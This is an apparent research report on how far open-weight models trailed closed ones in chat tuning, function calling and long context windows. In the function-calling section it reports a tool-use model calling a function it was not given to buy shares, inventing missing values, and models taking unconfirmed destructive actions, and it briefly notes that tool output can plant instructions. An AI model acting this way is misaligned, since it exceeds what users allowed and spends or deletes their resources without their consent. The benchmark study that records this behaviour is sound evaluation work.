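The imitation models had largely learned style. GPT-4 rated plain LLaMA's tone as authoritative 57% of the time, and the imitation models' tone about 98% of the time. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model trained on the most data also did so in 81% of cases, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one. GPT-4 showed much the same bias as a judge, which casts doubt on the 90% figure.

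Imitation worked for a narrow skill. Gudibande and colleagues trained the larger LLaMA on about 6,000 questions and answers that resembled Natural Questions, and its score on that benchmark rose to 27, close to ChatGPT's. They concluded that broad imitation would need far more data, and that open developers would gain more from better base models.

ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the study's test questions, which would exaggerate its lead, and the researchers did not try adding RLHF to their imitation models. They also left programming questions out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. Still, the results suggest that Vicuna's 92% probably reflected how much its answers looked like ChatGPT's more than its knowledge or problem-solving ability.

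### When an open model passed ChatGPT in blind votes

LMSYS soon offered a better test. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the group presented a website where a visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

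1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 65 points beats it about 59% of the time. Because visitors write their own questions, developers cannot train on a fixed set in advance. The Arena therefore serves as a held-out test of what people like, though people still have a weakness for confident style.

Vicuna-13B topped the first Chatbot Arena leaderboard in early May 2023, but that leaderboard included no OpenAI models. LMSYS added GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to programmers, in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). The exact model that ChatGPT launched with was never included, so the closest substitute is the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

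As of 22 June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rated GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1130 and the open Guanaco-33B at 1065. In a table dated 2 August, hosted by Hugging Face (2023), the gap had shrunk to 26 points, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1122 and a larger Vicuna model at 1096. The 7 December edition of LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo separately and calculated ratings differently. It rated the March version at 1106 and the best open model, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, at 1105. The open model had received only 2,922 votes, too few for a one-point difference to matter, so the two were tied 372 days after ChatGPT's release.

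Mixtral 8x7B then moved slightly ahead of GPT-3.5. The French company Mistral posted the model's base weights on 8 December and a full description on 11 December, according to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open-source LLM, surpassing GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that the chat version, Mixtral Instruct, came out with the description. The Decoder's *You can now test Mixtral 8x7b and Gemini Pro for free* called Mixtral and GPT-3.5 tied in the Arena shortly after Mixtral joined, and a 9 January 2024 update to the earlier article put Mixtral just ahead.

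The lag should be measured to the release of the winning model, Mixtral, which came out 376 days after ChatGPT's launch. Votes had confirmed Mixtral's lead by 9 January, 405 days after the launch. It is somewhat uncertain whether Mixtral matched GPT-3.5, because its lead was small and The Decoder does not specify the version of GPT-3.5. If a tie counts as a match, the models in the December table that were new in November would make the date earlier by a few weeks at most.

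Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, had not caught up. Touvron and colleagues had found it roughly level with some closed models in their own human evaluation, but in December its largest version had an Arena rating of 1069, 37 points below the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also ranked below the larger Vicuna, which had a rating of 1093 without RLHF. However, Llama 2-Chat scored higher than Vicuna on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with 63.0% against 59.2%. This fits the finding that training a model to imitate another can please voters more than it improves the model's knowledge.

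Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Mixtral Instruct both used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Huang and colleagues explain that this avoids keeping three or four models in memory and generating new answers throughout training. Open developers thus matched ChatGPT in the votes partly by replacing the most difficult step in its training.

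Public test scores point to a similar date, though ChatGPT launched without any. Touvron and colleagues, citing figures OpenAI published in 2023, list GPT-3.5 at 70.0% on MMLU and 48.1% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The largest Llama 2 base model scored nearly as high on MMLU, at 68.9%, but only 29.9% on HumanEval. Mistral reported that Mixtral, released 373 days after ChatGPT, matched or beat GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks. That is at least six months earlier than the July 2024 date that Cloutier and colleagues found with their own four tests, though Mistral was reporting on its own model.

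### Reproducing OpenAI's original experiment

On 24 March 2024, Huang and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI summarisation project that Stiennon and colleagues had published three and a half years earlier, in September 2020. They were the first to reproduce openly how its results improved with model size. None of the chatbots above showed that outsiders could reproduce OpenAI's results.

Huang and colleagues could build on OpenAI's release of 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, one of its smaller trained models and the code to run it. But RLHF has many small settings that can make training fail, general answers are hard to evaluate, and each attempt takes a long time. Huang and colleagues chose to work on summaries partly because summaries are short and their faults are easier to spot.

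Huang and colleagues' paper lists 25 details that they had to get right. For example, programmers often use the same symbol to mark the end of a text and to fill empty space in a batch of examples. The training program ignores the filler, and therefore the end marker too, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on. Another detail was a fixed penalty for any summary that did not end properly, which they inferred partly from OpenAI's released model, whose summaries always stopped in time.

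They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, and GPT-3.5 preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The improvement with size is more convincing because it appeared at several stages of training.

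The lag of three and a half years is partly due to a lack of attempts. StableVicuna had used the same three steps eleven months earlier, and a company that wants a useful chatbot has little reason to check every setting against a paper on Reddit posts. The later date is still the relevant one for researchers who want to know why a method works.

### The lags for RLHF chat

By late 2024, a small open model could match the early ChatGPT. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 on twelve tests, compared with 64.7 for a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2026, open chat models compete with far stronger systems, and the best of them are about four months behind the closed frontier on average, according to Epoch AI's comparison from that year.

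The row below counts from ChatGPT's release. Starting with InstructGPT adds 307 days to each figure.

| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF chat | 120 days (Vicuna) | 213–243 days (Llama 2-Chat), or 149 if weights needing approval count (StableVicuna) | No launch score; 373 days on scores published later (Mixtral) | 376 days (Mixtral Instruct) | 721–731 days (Tülu 3), or at most 372 for a simpler recipe (Tülu 2) |

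## Function calling

Function calling lets a language model use other software by writing requests in a format that a program can read. OpenAI released the feature on 13 June 2023, with models trained to detect when a function was needed and to write the request in the correct format. Researchers in Berkeley had, 17 days earlier, released a model that wrote calls to outside software, but an open model documented as having both skills came out more than eight months after OpenAI's release.

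### How a function call works

Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to answer questions about deliveries. The shop's programmer first describes a function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for listing the fields that a piece of data must contain:

```
{"name": "find_order",
 "description": "Look up where an order is",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "integer"}},
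   "required": ["order_id"]}}
```

The shop's program sends this description to the model along with a customer's question about order 4417. Instead of answering, the model returns a structured request:

```
{"name": "find_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 4417}}
```

The program, acting as the scaffold, searches the shop's database and returns the result to the model, for example that the parcel is due on Friday. The model then writes a sentence for the customer. If the customer had only said hello, the model should have replied without requesting a function call.

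Programmers could already get something similar by pasting the description into a prompt and asking for JSON. With prompting alone, though, a model may add text around the JSON or invent a field, either of which can stop the program, and it may request a function when none is needed. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when a question called for a function and to return JSON that fitted the description. On the day of the release, Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, described the feature as effectively the ReAct pattern, an existing way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and actions, with models fine-tuned to carry it out.

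OpenAI warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that the model would follow. It advised developers to use trusted tools and to ask the user before the program sent an email, posted online or bought something.

### Tool-using models before June 2023

By 9 February 2023, 124 days before OpenAI released function calling, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues had trained GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools (*Toolformer*, 2023). The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

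Toolformer largely produced its own training data. After seeing a few examples, GPT-J inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them. The researchers then measured the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted the words that came next. They kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. A call to the calculator therefore stayed in the text only if the answer helped to predict what followed. Fine-tuning on this text taught the model when to call a tool as well as how. On three tests of completing factual statements, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 points, and it also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large.

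Gorilla (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was closer to OpenAI's feature. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to write calls to 1,645 machine-learning models in three online collections. Without documentation to consult, Gorilla chose the right call for 59% to 84% of the test questions, depending on the collection, compared with 18% to 39% for GPT-4 and zero for LLaMA without the extra training. The researchers ran this comparison themselves, Gorilla had trained on the same three collections, and GPT-4 had written the training questions. As with the imitation of ChatGPT, training on a narrow skill could improve a small model a lot.

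The Gorilla project released its first weights on 27 May 2023, according to its list of releases. Counting them as the open version of function calling gives a lag of minus 17 days, but this uses a looser definition for Gorilla than for OpenAI. If any model that writes calls to outside software counts, OpenAI's start date must also be earlier, because ChatGPT plugins already did this. Patil and colleagues mention such plugins in their paper.

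Function calling is better defined as letting a developer describe any function at the time of use and get back a structured call to it. Toolformer had a fixed set of tools, so it does not qualify. Gorilla is harder to rule out, since one version could use documentation placed in its prompt and adapt when that documentation changed. However, its developers trained and tested it only on calls that load machine-learning models, and it wrote those calls as program code. It seems fairer to treat both as precursors and to start looking for reproductions after June 2023.

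### The open versions

| Open version | Date | Days after OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---:|
| Toolformer (paper) | 9 February 2023 | −124 |
| Gorilla | 27 May 2023 | −17 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions v0 and v1 | 16 November 2023 | 156 |
| NexusRaven-V2 | 5 December 2023 | 175 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 25–26 February 2024 | 257–258 |

The 175 days for NexusRaven-V2 consist of 17 days in June, 153 from July to November and 5 in December.

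The first OpenFunctions model, v0, took a user's request and a function description and returned JSON with the arguments filled in. v1 could also choose between several functions. Neither is documented as able to recognise when no function is needed, one of the two abilities OpenAI had trained. The Gorilla project lists this ability, which it calls relevance detection, only for v2. By a strict standard, v2 could therefore count as the first full reproduction, with a lag of 257 or 258 days.

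The first open model may also have come earlier than November. In *NexusRaven*, Srinivasan, Dong and colleagues (2023) described a 13-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-3.5 in their own test and beat GPT-4 when a second component looked up worked examples. They avoided training on GPT-4's outputs because legal terms often restrict using such data in competing products. They promised in the abstract to release the model after peer review but gave no date, so the lag of 156 days is an upper limit.

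### Who ran the comparisons

All the early claims of parity with OpenAI came from the developers of the open models. Nexusflow announced that the second version of its NexusRaven model succeeded up to 7% more often than the then-latest GPT-4. insideHPC's *Nexusflow Unveils Open-source Generative AI Model* (2023) attributes the figure to the company, and SiliconANGLE's *Nexusflow’s latest AI model outperforms GPT-4 in software tool usage* (2023) also presents the result as a claim.

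Less than three months later, NexusRaven-V2 did far worse on a rival's test. The Gorilla team released OpenFunctions v2 and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) within about a day of each other in February 2024. In the results Gorilla published with its model, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 85.1%, OpenFunctions v2 83.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.2% and NexusRaven-V2 55.7%. The two tests used different questions and different versions of GPT-4, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but each model looked best on its own developer's test.

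The same results include the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with which OpenAI introduced function calling. It scored 54.2%, slightly below NexusRaven-V2. OpenAI published no score at launch, so this is the closest substitute, and it comes from a team with no reason to favor Nexusflow. The comparison is still unreliable, because the June version probably lost many points by being limited to one call per reply when the test often required several.

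In March 2024, proprietary models still held nine of the top ten places. Willison (2024), in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, noted that Gorilla's own model was the only exception.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores calls

For single calls, the leaderboard's checker converts the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and compares the function's name and arguments with a reference answer. It ignores differences in layout, and in the original Gorilla test it also ignored some optional arguments. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that this method can easily cover thousands of functions without running them.

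Some questions need parallel calls. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Boston and San Francisco, the model should call the same function twice, once for each city. For other questions, the model has to choose among several functions, or make no call if none of them fits.

Multi-turn conversations need a different scoring method because many sequences of calls can lead to the same result. The leaderboard has 800 such conversations in eight simulated services, including a file system, a travel agency and a stock-trading account. The checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the service and the reference calls on another. After each user turn, the two copies must be in the same visible state, and the model's results must include the results of the reference calls. In a quarter of the conversations, a necessary function is missing at first, and in another quarter, the user leaves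 out a necessary detail.

The leaderboard has become much broader than what OpenAI released in 2023. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes four versions. The first covered single and parallel calls, the second added functions and questions contributed by companies and open-source users, and the third added conversations. The fourth, announced on 17 July 2025| added web search, which deep-research agents also rely on, and managing a memory. EvalScope's *bfcl_v4* gives the current formula:

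Overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

"Agentic" covers search and memory, "live" covers the contributed questions, and "hallucination" tests whether the model avoids calling irrelevant functions. Single-turn calls made up most of the original test but now contribute only 20% of the score, so overall scores from 2024 and 2026 cannot be compared to measure a lag.

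The format of function calls is also changing. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares JSON calls with calls that the model writes as a short program. On 309 questions from the benchmark's fourth version, 11 of 14 models did at least as well with programs as with JSON, and two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models each scored 10.6 points higher. On parallel calls, programs scored 14.1 points lower on average.

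### Open models on the current leaderboard

By April 2026, an open-weight model was close to the top of the BFCL leaderboard. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page by an independent tracker, records the official leaderboard as last updated on 12 April and unchanged as of 26 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 77.5. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from Z.ai, came fourth with 72.4, ahead of OpenAI's o3 (63.1) and GPT-5.2 (55.9). The newest closed models are missing, so these scores do not show how far open models are behind today's frontier.

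The formula helps to explain GLM-4.6's lead over GPT-5.2. Its agentic score is the average of 77.50 for search and 55.70 for memory, which is 66.60. The overall score is then

0.4 × 66.60 + 0.3 × 68.00 + 0.1 × (80.90 + 87.56 + 84.96) = 72.38

GPT-5.2 scored 28.12 on multi-turn conversations, compared with 68.00 for GLM-4.6. These conversations make up 30% of the overall score, so the difference accounts for 12 of the 16.5 points between the two models. GLM-4.6 also led on the older, single-turn questions, but by less than six points. Open models' standing on this leaderboard therefore depends heavily on the multi-turn test.

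### Long conversations with tools

Two independent studies from late 2026 found that the multi-turn test does not detect serious mistakes. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 26 models on the test's 800 conversations. xLAM-2-70b, an open-weight model trained specially for tool use, scored highest, at 77.5%. The open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 69.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%.

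Zhao and colleagues then checked whether each model ever responded correctly when something was missing. When the user left out a detail, the model should have asked for it. The 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 asked in only 19.5% of these conversations, but the leaderboard's checker passed it in 65.5%. It often made up a value, and the conversation recovered once the user supplied the real one. When a function was missing, the model often called it anyway. In one case it tried to buy 150 Tesla shares through a function it had not been given, then placed the order again when the function became available.

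The ranking changed completely on τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer talks to a model that must follow a company's written rules. In the retail part, GPT-5 completed 86.8% of the tasks, the open-weight Qwen3-14B completed 56.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 completed 5.3%. The xLAM-2 model never changed the shop's database, so it could pass only the tasks that required no change. This suggests that its high score on the Berkeley test reflects training for that style of test more than a general skill. Zhao and colleagues ran τ²-bench only on open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, not on GLM 5.1 or other large open models, so the result does not show how far behind the best open models are.

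The Berkeley checker compares only results and final states, so a model can also make unnecessary calls without losing points. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) rescored the conversations and failed any in which the model repeated certain actions or took a destructive step that the user had not requested, such as deleting a file, messaging someone or spending money. Under the official rules, an 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 model averaged 70.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9%. Under the stricter rules, Sonnet averaged 59.1% and the xLAM-2 model averaged 53.6%. The ranking of the open models hardly changed, although the study included none above 8 billion parameters.

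OpenAI's 2023 advice to confirm important actions has had little effect on how models behave by default. Kovalenko and Redchych tested models with a simulated user who could answer questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six while getting every such action confirmed. Models can ask for confirmation more reliably when the rules require it. τ²-bench requires the customer's consent before any change to the database, and the closed models obtained it for at least 89% of their changes. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b obtained it for 83% to 92%, but Qwen3-14B for only 29% to 34%.

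### The lags for function calling

None of these results is a held-out match, because the questions in both benchmarks are public. The full recipe is also hard to date. The Gorilla project says its published data were enough to retrain the original Gorilla from an existing base model. Its repository also contains data and scripts for the first two OpenFunctions models, but it is unclear when these data and scripts were released. NexusRaven-V2 does not qualify as a full recipe, because the European Open Source AI Index's *NexusRaven* entry lists its base model's training data as undisclosed.

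| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | At most 156 days (OpenFunctions v0), or −17 if Gorilla counts | At most 156 days (OpenFunctions v0), or 257–258 if the model must also know when not to call (OpenFunctions v2) | No launch score; 175 days on a later test (NexusRaven-V2) | Not measured | Undated (OpenFunctions v0 and v1, fine-tuning only) |

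## Long context windows

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, including the user's instructions, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Frontier labs lengthened it in two big steps, to 100,000 tokens in May 2023 and to a million in February 2024. Both times, open developers released models with comparable advertised lengths within weeks, but they took about six months or more to produce models that could make good use of such long texts.

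### Why long inputs are expensive

A window of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) holds about 75,000 English words. Developers often round window sizes, so 128K usually means 131,072 tokens.

To predict the next token, a language model combines information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The model computes several lists of numbers for every token, including a query and a key. It multiplies the current token's query (q) by the key (k) of each earlier token to get a score for that pair, then converts the scores into weights:

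weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the softmax function turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A token with a high weight strongly influences the prediction.

A model scores each token against every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs to score. The first LLaMA could take 2,048 tokens, or about two million pairs. A text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, and one of a million tokens has about 500 billion.

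*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states that attention can take more than 90% of the computing time at a million tokens. Alibaba's team reduced this time with sparse attention, which computes scores only for the tokens likely to matter. Together with other improvements, this let their models process a million-token input three to seven times faster.

### Stretching a model trained on short text

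Training a model on long texts from the start is expensive, so open developers usually take an existing model and stretch its window. The main obstacle is the way the model keeps track of word order. LLaMA and many later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a flat surface and rotates it around the centre. For a token at position m, pair number j turns by the angle

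m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

Queries and keys rotate at the same rates, so the effect of position on an attention score depends only on how far apart the two tokens are.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 64 such pairs. The fastest makes a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. During training on texts of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turned at most about 14 degrees. A longer text produces angles that never occurred in training, which can make the attention scores enormous.

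In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured how LLaMA performs on texts longer than its 2,048-token window. They used perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On a collection of books, LLaMA's perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. Training it on longer texts, with no other change, extended the window it could use only to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 batches.

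The researchers, who worked at Meta, instead squeezed the new positions into the old range. If L is the original window and L′ the longer one, position interpolation replaces each position m with

m × L / L′

To double a window of 2,048 tokens, the program multiplies every position by 2,048/4,096, or one half. Token 3,000 gets position 1,500, token 3,001 gets position 1,500.5, and no token gets a position beyond the range used in training. The half positions are new to the model, but attention scores change smoothly between whole-number positions. The researchers proved a limit on the resulting error that is at least 600 times smaller than the limit for positions beyond the training range.

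After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the smallest LLaMA could take 32,768 tokens, 16 times as many as before. Its perplexity on the books fell to 6.8 when it used the whole window, so the extra text helped it predict. The stretched models did slightly worse on some standard short-text tests.

Position interpolation slows all the pairs equally, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, report that models stretched this way began to degrade at about eight times their original window. Their own method, YaRN, slows only the pairs that need it. It replaces each θ with

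(1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ

where s is L′/L, the factor by which the window grows. The value of γ depends on r, the number of full turns that a pair makes within the original window. For LLaMA models, γ is 0 if r is below 1, it is 1 if r is above 32, and in between it is (r − 1)/31.

For example, stretching Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 gives s = 32. The fastest pair turns about 650 times within the original window, so YaRN leaves its speed unchanged. The slowest makes less than a tenth of a turn, so YaRN slows it 32-fold, just as position interpolation would. A pair that makes 16.5 turns has γ = 0.5, so it keeps about 52% of its speed.

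YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is about 1.8 in this example. This concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. Fine-tuning the 128K models took 600 steps on text cut into pieces of only 64K tokens.

Hobbyists developed some of these methods in public. Just before Meta's researchers released their paper, they learned of a blog post by kaiokendev, who had used the same idea to extend a window from 2,000 tokens to 8,000. Another variant first appeared in a Reddit post. So within weeks of Anthropic's release, open developers had access to published methods for extending a window with little compute.

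### A hundred thousand tokens

In May 2023, Anthropic expanded the context window of its chatbot Claude from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. To demonstrate this, the company changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* and gave the whole 72,000-token novel to a fast version of the model. When asked what was different, the model answered correctly in 22 seconds.

Anthropic announced a longer context window for Claude on 11 May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT rival Anthropic’s Claude can now read a novel* (2023). At first, only Anthropic's business partners could use it, through the company's API. At the time, GPT-4 could take 32,768 tokens.

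Six days earlier, on 5 May, MosaicML had released MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+, an open model for reading and writing stories. *Introducing MPT-7B* (Willison, 2023) described its window of 65,000 tokens as previously unheard of. MosaicML had trained the base model from scratch in nine and a half days for $200,000.

| Open version | Advertised window (tokens) | Date | Days after Claude's 100,000 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
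| MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+ | 65,000 | 5 May 2023 | −6 |
| Llama 2 stretched with YaRN (paper) | 128K | September 2023 | 113–142 |

Whether open developers were ahead or behind depends on whether 65,000 tokens is enough. StoryWriter's window was twice as long as GPT-4's, and MosaicML had also demonstrated its technology on *The Great Gatsby*. Open developers were first if the technique is reading a short novel in one go, but if the window must hold at least 100,000 tokens, they lagged by about four months (113 days, ending on 1 September).

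Other open models hardly change this result. Meta's Code Llama came out shortly before the YaRN paper, so counting it would shorten the lag slightly. It used a related method, and Meta said it could handle up to 100,000 tokens. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, later offered 200,000 tokens.

A scaffold can also let a model with a short window process a long document, by having the model summarise one piece at a time and then combine the summaries. Such scaffolds are not reproductions under the definition used here, because the model never has the whole text in its window. SiliconANGLE points out that each summary omits details, which the model then cannot compare with later parts.

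### A million tokens

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window of a million tokens, in February 2024. In the same month, researchers at Berkeley published the Large World Model (LWM), an open model with 7 billion parameters and the same advertised window. The two were at most 28 days apart, whichever came first.

More open models with million-token windows followed in 2024, including Gradient's versions of Llama 3 with extended context windows and a 9-billion-parameter model in the GLM-4 series. In January 2025, about 11 months after Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba released two Qwen2.5-1M models. The same month, the Chinese company MiniMax presented a long-context model in *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) and advertised a window of four million tokens. Meta later advertised a window of ten million tokens for Llama 4.

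Advertised windows still vary among open models. In July 2026, Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* tested leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 850,000 to a million tokens, but the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on only 200,000.

### How much of the window a model can use

Developers often support an advertised context length with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide one fact, such as a number, in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model to find it. The test is too easy to be good evidence of how well a model reads. Yang and colleagues tried it on ordinary Qwen2.5 models trained on texts of at most 32K tokens. Without further training, these models found the number more than 80% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens when a program mapped long distances between tokens onto shorter, familiar ones.

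*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test with 13 tasks. In some, the model has to find several hidden facts or ignore many false ones that look similar. In another, the text contains scattered statements such as X1 = 12345 and X2 = X1, and the model has to list every variable with a given value. In others, the model has to find the most common words in a long list or answer questions when only a few paragraphs are relevant. A program generates 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens.

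A length counts as effective if the model averages at least 85.6% on the 13 tasks, which is what a small Llama 2 model scored at 4K. Of the 17 models tested, all with claimed windows of 32K or more, 16 fell below this threshold before reaching their claimed length. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was tested only up to 128K, about an eighth of its window. All 15 open models fell short, although nearly all had scored almost perfectly on the simple needle test.

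The project's *RULER* leaderboard has since added newer models:

| Model | Weights | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 1M | over 128K | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | Closed | 128K | 64K | 81.2 |
| LWM 7B | Open | 1M | under 4K | 65.0 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 70B | Open | 1M | 16K | 72.1 |
| Yi-34B | Open | 200K | 32K | 77.3 |
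| GLM-4 9B | Open | 1M | 64K | 83.1 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | Open | 256K | over 128K | 90.0 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | Open | 256K | over 128K | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | Open | 1M | over 128K | 92.2 |

LWM matched Gemini's advertised context window in the same month but failed even at 4K, partly because it was a weak model at any length, scoring only 82.3% on the shortest texts. Its score fell more gradually than those of many other models as the texts got longer.

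Yi-34B started well but failed in several ways. At 256K tokens, its score on finding one fact fell by about 40 points when the rest of the text consisted of similar false facts. When Hsieh and colleagues asked it for the most common words in a 128K-token list, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example in the instructions. On ordinary questions about long texts, it did little better than it did without the text.

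The two Jamba 1.5 models were the first open models on the leaderboard to pass at 128K. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released them in August 2024, six months after Gemini 1.5 Pro. The larger model scored slightly higher than Gemini at that length, but AI21 Labs reported that score itself. The smaller model's score of 90.0 is not marked as self-reported and is well above the threshold.

AI21 Labs built Jamba by combining attention with a mechanism that processes long texts with less computation, rather than by extending an ordinary model's context window. According to *Long Context Gets Up to Speed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Jamba needs no position encoding. At 262,144 tokens, the smaller Jamba generated about 62 tokens per second, compared with 41 for a Llama 3.1 model on the same hardware. The larger Jamba, however, did worse than other open models on popular general benchmarks.

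Alibaba trained on long texts, which is more expensive. It raised the length in stages, from 4K tokens to 32K, 64K, 128K and finally 256K. At each of the last three stages, three quarters of the texts had the new maximum length. Those three stages raised the 14-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 128K from 37.6 to 87.6. The score was 83.8 before the final stage, so training on 256K texts helped even at 128K. Further training on instructions raised the released model's score to 92.2.

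These scores may overstate how well the Qwen models handle long texts. Natural texts have few connections between distant passages, so Alibaba added artificial training exercises, such as finding a paragraph by keyword or putting shuffled paragraphs back in order. Some of these resemble RULER's tasks. Many of the newer leaderboard scores also come from the models' developers. The leaderboard lists two Qwen models as passing at 128K, although their scores of 85.1 and 84.4 are just below the threshold.

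### Tests on real documents and stories

Hsieh and colleagues recommend more realistic tests over their own RULER where these exist. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, 8K to 256K tokens long. The tasks include putting events in order, finding contradictions and tracing the effects of a software change. Five strong models drafted the questions, and human experts checked the answers. The researchers cut the middle out of any document that was too long for a model's window.

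Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 73.4, followed by GPT-5 at 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 69.9. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 67.8. MiniMax's model with a four-million-token window scored 45.0, lower than many models with 128K windows.

The results also give a rough measure of the lag in reading ability. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 49.4. The earliest open model in the comparison to beat it was DeepSeek-R1, which came out about eight months later, on 20 January 2025, and scored 60.1. The questions were new, so neither developer could have trained on them. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because the researchers did not test the original DeepSeek V3 from December 2024, and a March 2025 update to it scored 56.7.

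R1 also had the advantage of being trained to reason before answering, which has little to do with its context window. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 67.8 to 51.7, not far above GPT-4o's. Open developers therefore caught up on long texts partly by reproducing another frontier technique, reasoning.

Open models had still not caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro when the study appeared in January 2026, more than half a year after Google first offered it in the spring of 2025. The gap was largest on the second-hardest of four difficulty levels, where Gemini scored 81.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.7. On the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-5 at about 85.

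Fiction.LiveBench tests how well models follow stories. Epoch AI describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for writers, with each story cut to several lengths that keep the important details. The answers depend on what the characters know, the order of events and facts the text only implies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 was the first model to score 100% at 128,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. The article also says Llama 4's ten-million-token window was barely useful beyond simple word searches. The Decoder reports elsewhere that o3 became less accurate beyond 128,000 tokens and Gemini was steadier.

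Fiction.LiveBench has few questions, so each answer is worth about three points. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study of when open models pass the scores of closed ones, adds that the benchmark's grading method is undocumented. The benchmark is one of eight private ones on which the study found open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind overall, but the study gives no separate trend for long context.

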